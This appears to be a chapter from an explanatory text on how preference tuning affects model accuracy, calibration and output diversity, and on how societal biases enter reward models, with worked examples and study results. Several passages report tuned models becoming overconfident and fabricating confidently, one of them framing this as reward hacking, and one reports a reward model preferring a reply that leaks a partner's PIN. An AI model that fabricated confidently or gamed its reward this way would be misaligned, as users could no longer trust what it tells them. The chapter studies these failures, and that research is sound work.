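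## Does preference tuning make a model less accurate or less sure of what it knows?

Sycophancy lowers accuracy only when a user says something false, but preference tuning can also change how a model answers someone who has expressed no view. The model may give fewer correct answers, do worse on tasks unlike those the annotators compared, or become poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence no longer matches how often it is right. Researchers call the loss of performance on these other tasks the alignment tax, and they have usually measured it as accuracy. In recent open models, accuracy on knowledge tests has changed little after tuning, but calibration has become much worse.

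### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues encountered this alignment tax while training InstructGPT. After PPO, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, most notably SQuAD and DROP, which test answering questions about a passage; HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a description; and a French-to-English translation benchmark.

Few of the prompts behind the preference data tested reading comprehension. About 46% asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text. The reward therefore did little to preserve the policy's reading comprehension. The KL penalty probably didn't help much either, because training computes it on the same kinds of prompts.

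Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to mix in updates on pretraining text, which adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

$$+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The new term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text $z$ well, and γ sets its weight. This version, PPO-ptx, greatly reduced the drops in benchmark scores, and labellers liked its answers as much as before.

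InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3 on other measures. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT had both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so these comparisons don't show which stage helped. Li and colleagues later measured a fall in truthfulness after RLHF in other models. InstructGPT still made up facts, accepted false premises and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

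### Accuracy in newer models

Results are also mixed in more recent models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared pretrained and tuned versions of seven Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions from 14 fields, tuned versions were more accurate in three pairs and less accurate in four, by at most about three percentage points. Other skills improved much more. Gemma-3-12B went from 16% to 56% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and from 19% to 77% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum length.

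Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found accuracy gains in all six pairs they tested on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The average gain was 3.7 points.

Neither study isolates the effect of preference tuning. Both compare models before and after all of their later training, so a gain from one stage can hide a loss from another.

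### Outside the domain of the preference data

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separated the training stages by starting from the pretrained models Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B and adding one stage at a time. It compared five preference-tuning methods: DPO, PPO and GRPO, which appeared in earlier sections, plus KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from answers individually labelled as good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model.

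In their main test, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then had them summarise news articles. GPT-5-nano judged how often each model's summary beat a reference summary. The table gives the results for Llama when all the training data came from Reddit.

| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
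| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that methods which learn from a fixed set of comparisons (DPO, KTO and ORPO) specialise too much in their source domain. They think GRPO and PPO avoid this because they train on the policy's own answers, which change during training.

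But the gap is a poor measure of what a user would lose. On news articles, DPO, GRPO and PPO scored within two points of one another, and DPO's larger gap comes entirely from its better results on Reddit posts. PPO's gap is negative because the model became worse at summarising Reddit posts than it was after supervised fine-tuning, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to PPO's instability. Every method did far better on news than the untuned model, which had a gap of 29 points. In this test, changing domain made the improvement smaller.

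One of the study's safety tests did show a real loss. After supervised fine-tuning and ORPO on answers to requests about cybercrime, OLMo answered 47.7% of such requests safely, up from 35.9%. But it answered 41.9% of requests about violence and physical harm safely, down from 48.2%.

The automated judge missed some of the damage. When Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested them on questions from AskCulinary, win rates hardly changed. But one model answered a question about whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour by describing fat running off the pan and starting a fire in the oven. A second judge, instructed to penalise answers in the wrong community's style, lowered the win rate of the Llama model tuned with DPO on engineering data from 61.5% to 57.6%.

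### A remedy that makes answers alike

The best remedy in the study was pseudo-labelling. A larger model writes answers to prompts from the new domain, and training treats each answer as preferred to the original one in the dataset. With DPO, this raised Llama's win rate on news articles from 58.1% to 78.5%. Most of the benefit came from the choice of domain, since the same larger model's answers to Reddit prompts raised the win rate only to 62.9%. A tenth of the synthetic data worked about as well as the full set. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, without preference tuning, did better than DPO, reaching 83.4%.

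But preference tuning also made the summaries less varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in meaning, where 0 means they were all alike. The score was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudo-labelling, it was 0.07 or 0.08 for DPO, KTO and ORPO, and between 0.22 and 0.25 for PPO and GRPO.

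Summaries of different articles also became more alike. Articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all produced summaries that began with "The article discusses". Phrases from this template appeared in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries, close to the rate for the larger model it had learned from, but in only about 0.2% of summaries written by people or by the model trained on Reddit. Each summary was fluent, and the judge was given only one at a time, so it could not detect the repetition. Some uniformity may be welcome in news summaries, since sixteen summaries of one article should agree on the facts.

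### How to measure confidence

A model that gives the same answer sixteen times out of sixteen looks certain, which is misleading unless such answers are nearly always right. Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three measures of a model's confidence: the probability it gives to its answer, a statement such as "I am 80% sure", and behaviour that a reader would take as a sign of doubt, such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly calibrated by another, and users normally see only the text.

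The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, counting each bin in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are correct, the gap is 20 points. If there are no other answers, the ECE is also 20 points. If the model also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 are correct, the second bin has no gap. The first bin then holds a quarter of the answers, so the overall ECE is a quarter of 20, or 5 points.

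A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time gets a perfect ECE if it assigns 70% confidence to every answer. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), avoids this problem. It is 0.21 for this model, 0.25 if the model assigns 90% to every answer, and 0 if it assigns 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones. ECE also depends on how the researcher chooses the bins.

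### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was an early public account of the problem. It showed that the model was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after RLHF than before. Few developers have published calibration results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For all nine, the developers reported results on many capability and safety benchmarks but no measure of calibration.

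The best recent figures therefore come from outside researchers working with open models. This is what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for their six pairs, using the same plain prompt for both versions:

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% → 68.8% | 6.6 → 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% → 78.6% | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% → 69.8% | 4.3 → 24.0 |
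| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% → 82.1% | 4.0 → 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% → 57.0% | 6.2 → 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% → 74.4% | 10.3 → 22.3 |
| Average change | +3.7 points | +13.1 |

Putting the question in the chat format that users normally get added another 2.7 points of calibration error and 1.1 points of accuracy. (The paper describes counting the probabilities of all four options, but its figures are too high for that and fit the usual method, which counts only the chosen answer.)

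Calibration also worsened on harder questions in Hu and colleagues' seven pairs. ECE on MMLU-Pro was between 2 and 7 points before tuning and between 33 and 66 points afterwards. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy changed little.

The damage varies a great deal. Calibration error rose by 2 points in the larger Llama model and by 32 in the smaller Gemma, so the damage must depend heavily on how a developer carries out the tuning. The two studies measure the effect of tuning as a whole, so they can't show that preference comparisons caused the damage.

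Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, come closer to isolating the cause. They sample many answers to an open question, group those that mean the same ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and treat the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, pretrained models were well calibrated and tuned ones generally were not. In one model family with separate versions for each training stage, the DPO version was badly calibrated, while the pretrained and SFT versions were better. This suggests that preference tuning harms calibration, but a single family is weak evidence.

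### Why pretraining produces calibration

Nobody asks a pretrained model to be calibrated, but its training loss encourages it. Suppose that a model hesitates between two answers, and that the one it favours is right in 70% of such cases. If the model gives that answer a probability $q$, its average loss is

$$-\,0.7\log q \;-\; 0.3\log(1-q)$$

This loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61, and it rises to 0.76 at $q = 0.9$. An overconfident model could therefore lower its loss by giving its top answers less probability, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining already makes such easy improvements. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left, and give partial proofs for the other steps of the argument.

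The theory applies only if the model can predict which answer it will end up giving, because it has to adjust its confidence from the first word. It often can't when it reasons step by step first, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that such reasoning left even pretrained models poorly calibrated. Some of the overconfidence in today's reasoning models may therefore be unrelated to preference data.

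### Overconfidence from an unbiased reward

The pretraining loss tends to make a model calibrated, but RLHF replaces it with an objective that does not. RLHF can therefore make a calibrated model overconfident, even if the annotators are impartial and the reward model matches their preferences perfectly.

Take the 70% case again. The reference model gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30%, and each is right about that often. The annotators know no more than the model does, so they prefer the first answer in 70% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their choices give a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, and the ideal RLHF solution changes the odds between the two answers to

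$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

The tuned model gives the first answer 84% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 0.25. That answer is still right in only 70% of cases, so the calibration error rises from zero to 14 and 29 points respectively.

Accuracy meanwhile goes up. A single answer drawn from the reference model is right 58% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$), and one from the tuned model at β = 0.25 is right 69% of the time, because the tuned model almost always gives the likelier answer. The measurements follow the same pattern, with accuracy a little higher and confidence much too high. Favouring the likelier answer also accounts for part of the lost variety. Xiao and others, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, call this effect "preference collapse", in which tuning pushes aside alternative answers that may well be correct.

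### Raters and reward models that favour confidence

Human raters are not impartial, and they can judge an answer's tone faster than they can check its facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested how this affects their feedback, using generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness also distorted their judgement when they were specifically asked to mark errors, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The study also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

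How much this matters depends on how often annotators check the facts. Suppose they are comparing an assertive wrong answer with a hedged correct one. They choose the correct answer when they check, but otherwise go by tone and pick the assertive one 65% of the time. The wrong answer then wins most comparisons unless they check at least 23% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators had only minutes for each answer and approved many wrong ones.

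Reward models also prefer answers that sound confident. *One Bias After Another* found that five of them marked answers down for a single hedging phrase. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared identical copies of answers from RewardBench, one with a high confidence score attached and the other with a low one. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its benchmark pair.

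Few answers in ordinary preference data end with a numerical confidence score, so the test doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in tuned models comes from this bias. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and describes confident fabrication as a form of reward hacking, but it relies on earlier work for the claim about annotators.

### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

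Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue instead that some false statements are bound to arise in pretraining, wherever a model can't distinguish facts from plausible errors. They say these errors persist because developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, most of which reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

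One proposal is to change how existing benchmarks are scored, since adding new tests of hallucination would leave the old incentives in place. For example, if a model earned one point for a right answer, lost three for a wrong one and got zero for not answering, answering would raise its expected score only when its chance of being right was above 75%.

This explanation applies even without human raters or a faulty reward model. It also predicts that the model's probabilities will be overconfident. In the 70% case, a model that gives the first answer with probability $q$ scores $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$ on average, which is highest when $q$ is 1. Any training that rewards only correct answers, including training with verifiable rewards, pushes $q$ towards 1, so replacing human preferences with automatic checks wouldn't by itself restore calibration.

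The two explanations differ more over what a model writes. A test that checks only the final answer gives "Paris" and "I'm fairly sure it's Paris" the same score, but raters who dislike hedging and reward models that penalise it rate the first higher. Annotators' taste therefore seems to better explain an assertive tone, while test scoring seems to better explain why a model tends not to say "I don't know". Both could affect the same model, and none of these studies measures how much each contributes.

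### Merging a tuned model with its parent

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-probabilities by a constant before turning them back into probabilities. In the 70% case with β at 0.25, dividing by 5 restores the original 70% exactly. The correction is less exact in real models, and Hu and colleagues note that the method needs labelled examples for each task. It also can't recover lost accuracy, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

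They propose merging the tuned model with its pretrained parent instead. The two networks have the same structure, so one can average their weights, number by number:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

The main results use a variant that follows an arc rather than a straight line between the two sets of weights, but the plain average gave similar results. Merging requires no training. The table shows how it affected Gemma-3-12B.

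| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE (points) | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | Safety score on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 2.4 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 26.5 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 43.0 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 53.3 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

An equal merge of the untuned and tuned models halves the calibration error and answers more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than either model alone. For the 12B and 27B Gemma models, the best merge beat the tuned version by more than four points. This suggests that tuning had suppressed some knowledge without destroying it, so tuning can reduce accuracy slightly even where scores before and after look nearly the same.

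Hu and colleagues think that tuning moves the weights into a narrow region where the model is overconfident, and that averaging moves them back towards a broader one. This is their interpretation, and they have no formal theory of why a merged model should outperform both of the models it combines.

They describe the best merges as dominating the tuned model, which is true of accuracy and calibration on a given benchmark, but merging weakens other skills. The even merge of Gemma-3-12B follows far fewer instructions than the tuned version. For Llama-3.1-8B, a merge with λ at 0.9 cut calibration error on a set of reasoning tasks from 20 to 7 points and kept accuracy at 51%, but its IFEval score fell from 73% to 39%. The trade-off is better for the largest Gemma. At λ = 0.8, its calibration error on MMLU-Pro fell from 48 to 31 points and its accuracy rose by almost three points, while it lost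 five points on IFEval and one on the mathematics problems.

The more serious drawback of merging is reduced safety. Gemma-3-12B lost 28 of its 86 points on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, when the pretrained model had only a tenth of the weighting, and Qwen2.5-7B lost about as much. Hu and colleagues argue that merging creates no new risk for the public, because anyone can already download the pretrained model. But a developer who offered a merged model would still be giving users a less safe product, and the researchers call for rigorous safety testing before anyone uses one.

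### Asking about the answer as if the user had given it

Merging also requires access to the weights, so users of closed models can't do it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a partial remedy that only requires changing the prompt. They showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other as part of the user's message. Tuned models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked.

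Moving the answer into the user's message reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average across the six open models, and by 8 to 11 points in GPT-5.2. We would expect the reverse from a sycophantic model, since it should defer to the user's answer.

The models were still overconfident. The researchers asked how confident the model was in each of a question's four options, and these figures should add up to 100%. The totals were between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The method lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, so much of its benefit may come simply from lowering confidence that was too high. The researchers had also supplied the answers attributed to the model, and three of the four in each test were wrong. Further tests on mathematics and open-ended questions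 showed the same tendency, though calibration error fell by less, 6 to 18 points on average.

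## How do societal biases get into a reward model?

A reward model gives each reply a single score, even on topics such as abortion or immigration, where people with different backgrounds may have good reasons to rate the same reply differently. Developers can't check these replies against a right answer, as they can for a question about a capital city. Societal bias can enter the score through the annotators and their instructions, the way training merges their votes, and the pretrained language model that the developer started from.

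### Who rates the answers, and by what standard

Developers publish little about the people who produce most preference data. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, note that outsiders have only the limited documentation of some open datasets, a few technical reports and general surveys of crowd work. Annotators' backgrounds affect labelled data in general. Earlier studies, reviewed in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), found that people's beliefs and identities influence which texts they call toxic, and that language datasets and models match the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people better than those of others.

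For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded which language model replies different people preferred. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries, surveyed them about their backgrounds and recorded 8,011 of their conversations with 21 models. In the opening turn, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything they liked. The data therefore concentrate on subjects where people disagree and do not represent everyday chatbot use well.

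Participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and on average rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether a model should be aligned with their values. The average rating for this was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

Participants' backgrounds influenced what they asked about. Women and non-binary participants brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older participants brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones. So when annotators write their own prompts, leaving out a group also leaves out some of its questions. But differences in topic don't explain all the differences in ratings. People still differed over the answers to near-identical prompts, such as the versions of "Does God exist?" asked by seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

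Groups also ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, a Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings varied a lot between random samples of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from their US sample, took the model that those people rated highest on average, and checked how other participants had rated it. If all 100 were men, the population tended to get a worse model than if the 100 were representative. If all 100 were white, the population's average rating was, if anything, slightly higher, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the participant's first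 choice in only 45% of the opening turns where it appeared, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four. The simulation chose between finished models and did not train a reward model, so it shows how much the choice of people can matter but not how much bias training would add.

A reward model's biases depend on the instructions raters are given as well as on who the raters are. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave PRISM's participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer. The participants marked down refusals and, to a lesser extent, disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." A developer who wanted neutrality on controversial subjects might have told the same people to reward such answers, which would have produced a different reward model. PRISM's sample is also skewed towards white, Western and educated people, and all its participants spoke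 English.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could also distort the data. They hypothesise that annotators under sustained strain, for example from labelling harmful content, may start to favour answers that offer quick emotional validation. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their choices would shift in the same direction, and collecting more votes would not cancel the shift. The hypothesis is untested. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderation, and it is unclear how often the same workers also compare chatbot answers.

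### How averaging turns 70–30 into nearly 100–0

Even a perfectly representative group of annotators will disagree. Suppose that 70% of them prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% prefer B. These votes give the same reward gap as in the calibration example, about 0.85. This time, however, the reference model gives the two answers equally often, so ideal tuning sets the odds of A to B at

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

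| KL weight β | Odds of A to B | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

The tuned model reproduces the annotators' split at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it practically never gives the answer that almost a third of them prefer. As with overconfidence, this happens even when the reward model matches the annotators' votes exactly.

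This is an extreme case of preference collapse, because the minority's answer almost disappears. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces such collapse mainly to the reference model. If that model doesn't start from an even split, its own odds multiply the odds above. For example, if it gives A 99 times in 100, the tuned model gives B only 0.4% of the time even at β = 1, although 30% of annotators want B. If the reference model gives B 99 times in 100 instead, the tuned model gives A only 2.3% of the time, although 70% want A. The KL penalty that protects against over-optimisation can therefore also preserve the reference model's biases, and a more accurate reward model wouldn't remove them.

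Xiao and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and OPT (1.3 billion) as reference models. For many prompts, the reference model gave one of two sampled answers nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token makes an exact text less probable. A 99-to-1 split between two exact texts also doesn't imply a 99-to-1 split between the opinions in them, because thousands of different texts can express the same opinion.

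Their proposed remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big] \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

The reference model no longer appears in the solution, so a 70–30 preference always produces a 70–30 split. But the reference model also keeps the text coherent. Without it, the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the new term only for answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the preferences of the tuned model and those of the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

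Even a model that matched annotators' preferences exactly would serve the minority poorly. If 70% of users, like 70% of annotators, prefer A and the model gives A 70% of the time, users who prefer A get it 70% of the time, while users who prefer B get it only 30% of the time. On average, users get the answer they prefer 58% of the time. Always giving A would raise the average to 70%, but users who prefer B would never get it. Without information about which answer a user prefers, the model can serve one group better only by serving the other worse.

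### Separate rewards for separate groups

A developer could instead fit a separate reward model to each group's choices. Opposed preferences would then no longer cancel out, and the minority's reward model could score B above A by as much as the majority's scores A above B. If the developer also tuned a separate model for each group, everyone in the example would get the answer they prefer.

If everyone has to use the same model, the developer needs a rule for combining the rewards. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training for whichever group is worst off:

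$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward fitted to group $g$. In one test, one group preferred positive sentiment and another preferred short answers, and the tuned model wrote text that was both positive and short.

Those preferences are compatible. When preferences conflict, the max-min rule can only divide the answers between the groups. If both groups in the 70–30 example feel equally strongly and the reference model starts from an even split, the rule produces A half the time and B half the time. It would do the same if the groups made up 97% and 3% of the population, because the formula doesn't include group size. Some people would call that fair protection for a minority, and others would say it gives a few people too much influence.

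Separate rewards also require much more information. The developer has to know each annotator's group or infer it from their choices. Judging by Gao and colleagues' experiments, the developer also needs at least 2,000 or so comparisons from every group. PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, but most preference datasets don't. Someone must also decide which groups get their own reward, and people within a group still disagree. A developer who wants to serve each group a different model has to learn or guess which group a user belongs to, and a wrong guess could itself be a form of stereotyping.

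### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and it keeps some of that model's associations, so it can be biased even before they train it on annotators' choices.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, so they didn't have to choose which answers to test. In earlier work with the same method, a Gemma-based reward model had scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one had scored variations of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

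Christian and colleagues also tested word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 wordings of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing in 27 other prompts, the pattern reversed, which suggests that the rankings depended on the values the words express and not just on how common the words are.

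The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both families favoured communion words over agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but Llama-based models did so less. Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words on average, while Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3. The families also differed on a second set of word lists, which covered moral values such as care, loyalty and authority. For some of these values, the difference was in the same direction whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so it is harder to interpret as a preference.

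The same differences appeared in the language models' own probabilities, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also treated the change from one language model to another as an implied reward, in the way that DPO does, but weighted each token by how likely the models were to use it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models give a token. The weighting stops very rare tokens from dominating the results. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

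They then trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical settings and data. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With more data, about 100,000 comparisons, the gap largely disappeared. Reward models built on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, still differed from both even with that much data. Another research group's pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

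The controlled training runs show that the choice of base model affects a reward model's values even when the annotators are the same. A pretrained model can therefore affect a tuned model twice, because it shapes the reference model, whose leanings the KL penalty preserves, and may also have been the starting point for the reward model. However, a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" isn't a bias against any social group, and one-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation.

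### Whose opinions earn a high reward?

These causes usually operate together, and auditors who test a finished reward model see only their combined result. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of Americans in 60 demographic groups, using 493 questions from Pew Research surveys. Each reward model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The agreement between a reward model and a group, averaged over questions, was

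$$1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{reward model}},\, D_{\text{group}})}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$ measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of options, to turn one distribution into the other. Perfect agreement is 1.

Overall agreement depended mostly on the reward model. In a similar comparison with PRISM's participants, agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the groups' ranking by agreement tended to be similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was highest with people from the American South with less formal education, and lower with certain religious groups and people with strong political views.

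These results are hard to interpret because a reward model can have high agreement with a group just by scoring the options equally. Suppose a group splits 60–40 on a question with two options. A reward model that scores both options equally has a 50–50 distribution and an agreement of 0.90. One that scores the group's favourite option four points higher has a 98–2 distribution and an agreement of only 0.62, even though it would train a policy to give the answer that most of the group prefers. If some groups are more evenly divided than others, this effect could also explain part of the shared ordering.

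Elle also tested whether a reward model can adopt a group's point of view when prompted to, which would take far fewer resources than training a separate one. The prompts described a person from the group, asked the reward model to answer as a member of it, or included a survey question in which the respondent stated their background. None of the three methods reliably brought the scores closer to the group's opinions, and most reward models did better without them. On a test of stereotypes, the prompts made two reward models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely. The main tests used only one question format, and most of the data date from 2024, so newer reward models may respond better.

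### Lower scores for African American Language

Mire and colleagues looked at how people write rather than what they believe. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers translated 1,843 prompts from RewardBench into AAL, along with a better and a worse answer to each, using rules that AAL speakers had checked. They tested 17 reward models on the original and translated versions.

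All 17 reward models gave the better answer the higher score less often when the texts were in African American Language (AAL) than when they were in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher when the texts were in AAL. Mire and colleagues found that common preference datasets contain little AAL, which probably explains part of the drop.

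The reward models also gave AAL texts lower scores than their mainstream English equivalents. Even when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored the mainstream answer higher, by between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. A policy tuned on those scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. This is less clearly harmful to them than the errors in judging content. In one study that Mire and colleagues cite, AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

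The translations may account for some of the low scores. Reviewers rated translations from one of the two sets of rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural, and a reward model could mark down awkward text in any dialect. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference. However, those texts were mainly social media posts without prompts, which reward models don't normally score. The evidence that reward models judge answers less accurately in AAL is stronger than the evidence that they score text lower because it is in AAL, although both results for answers to prompts depend on translated text.

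### Stereotypes that cancel out in the average

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) is the broadest of these audits. It covers 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models and 11 of them policies tuned with DPO, whose implied rewards served as scores. Its test for stereotypes uses StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with alternative continuations. One context introduces a man as an Arab from the Middle East, and the continuations call him a pacifist or a probable terrorist. An unbiased reward model should prefer the stereotype about half the time.

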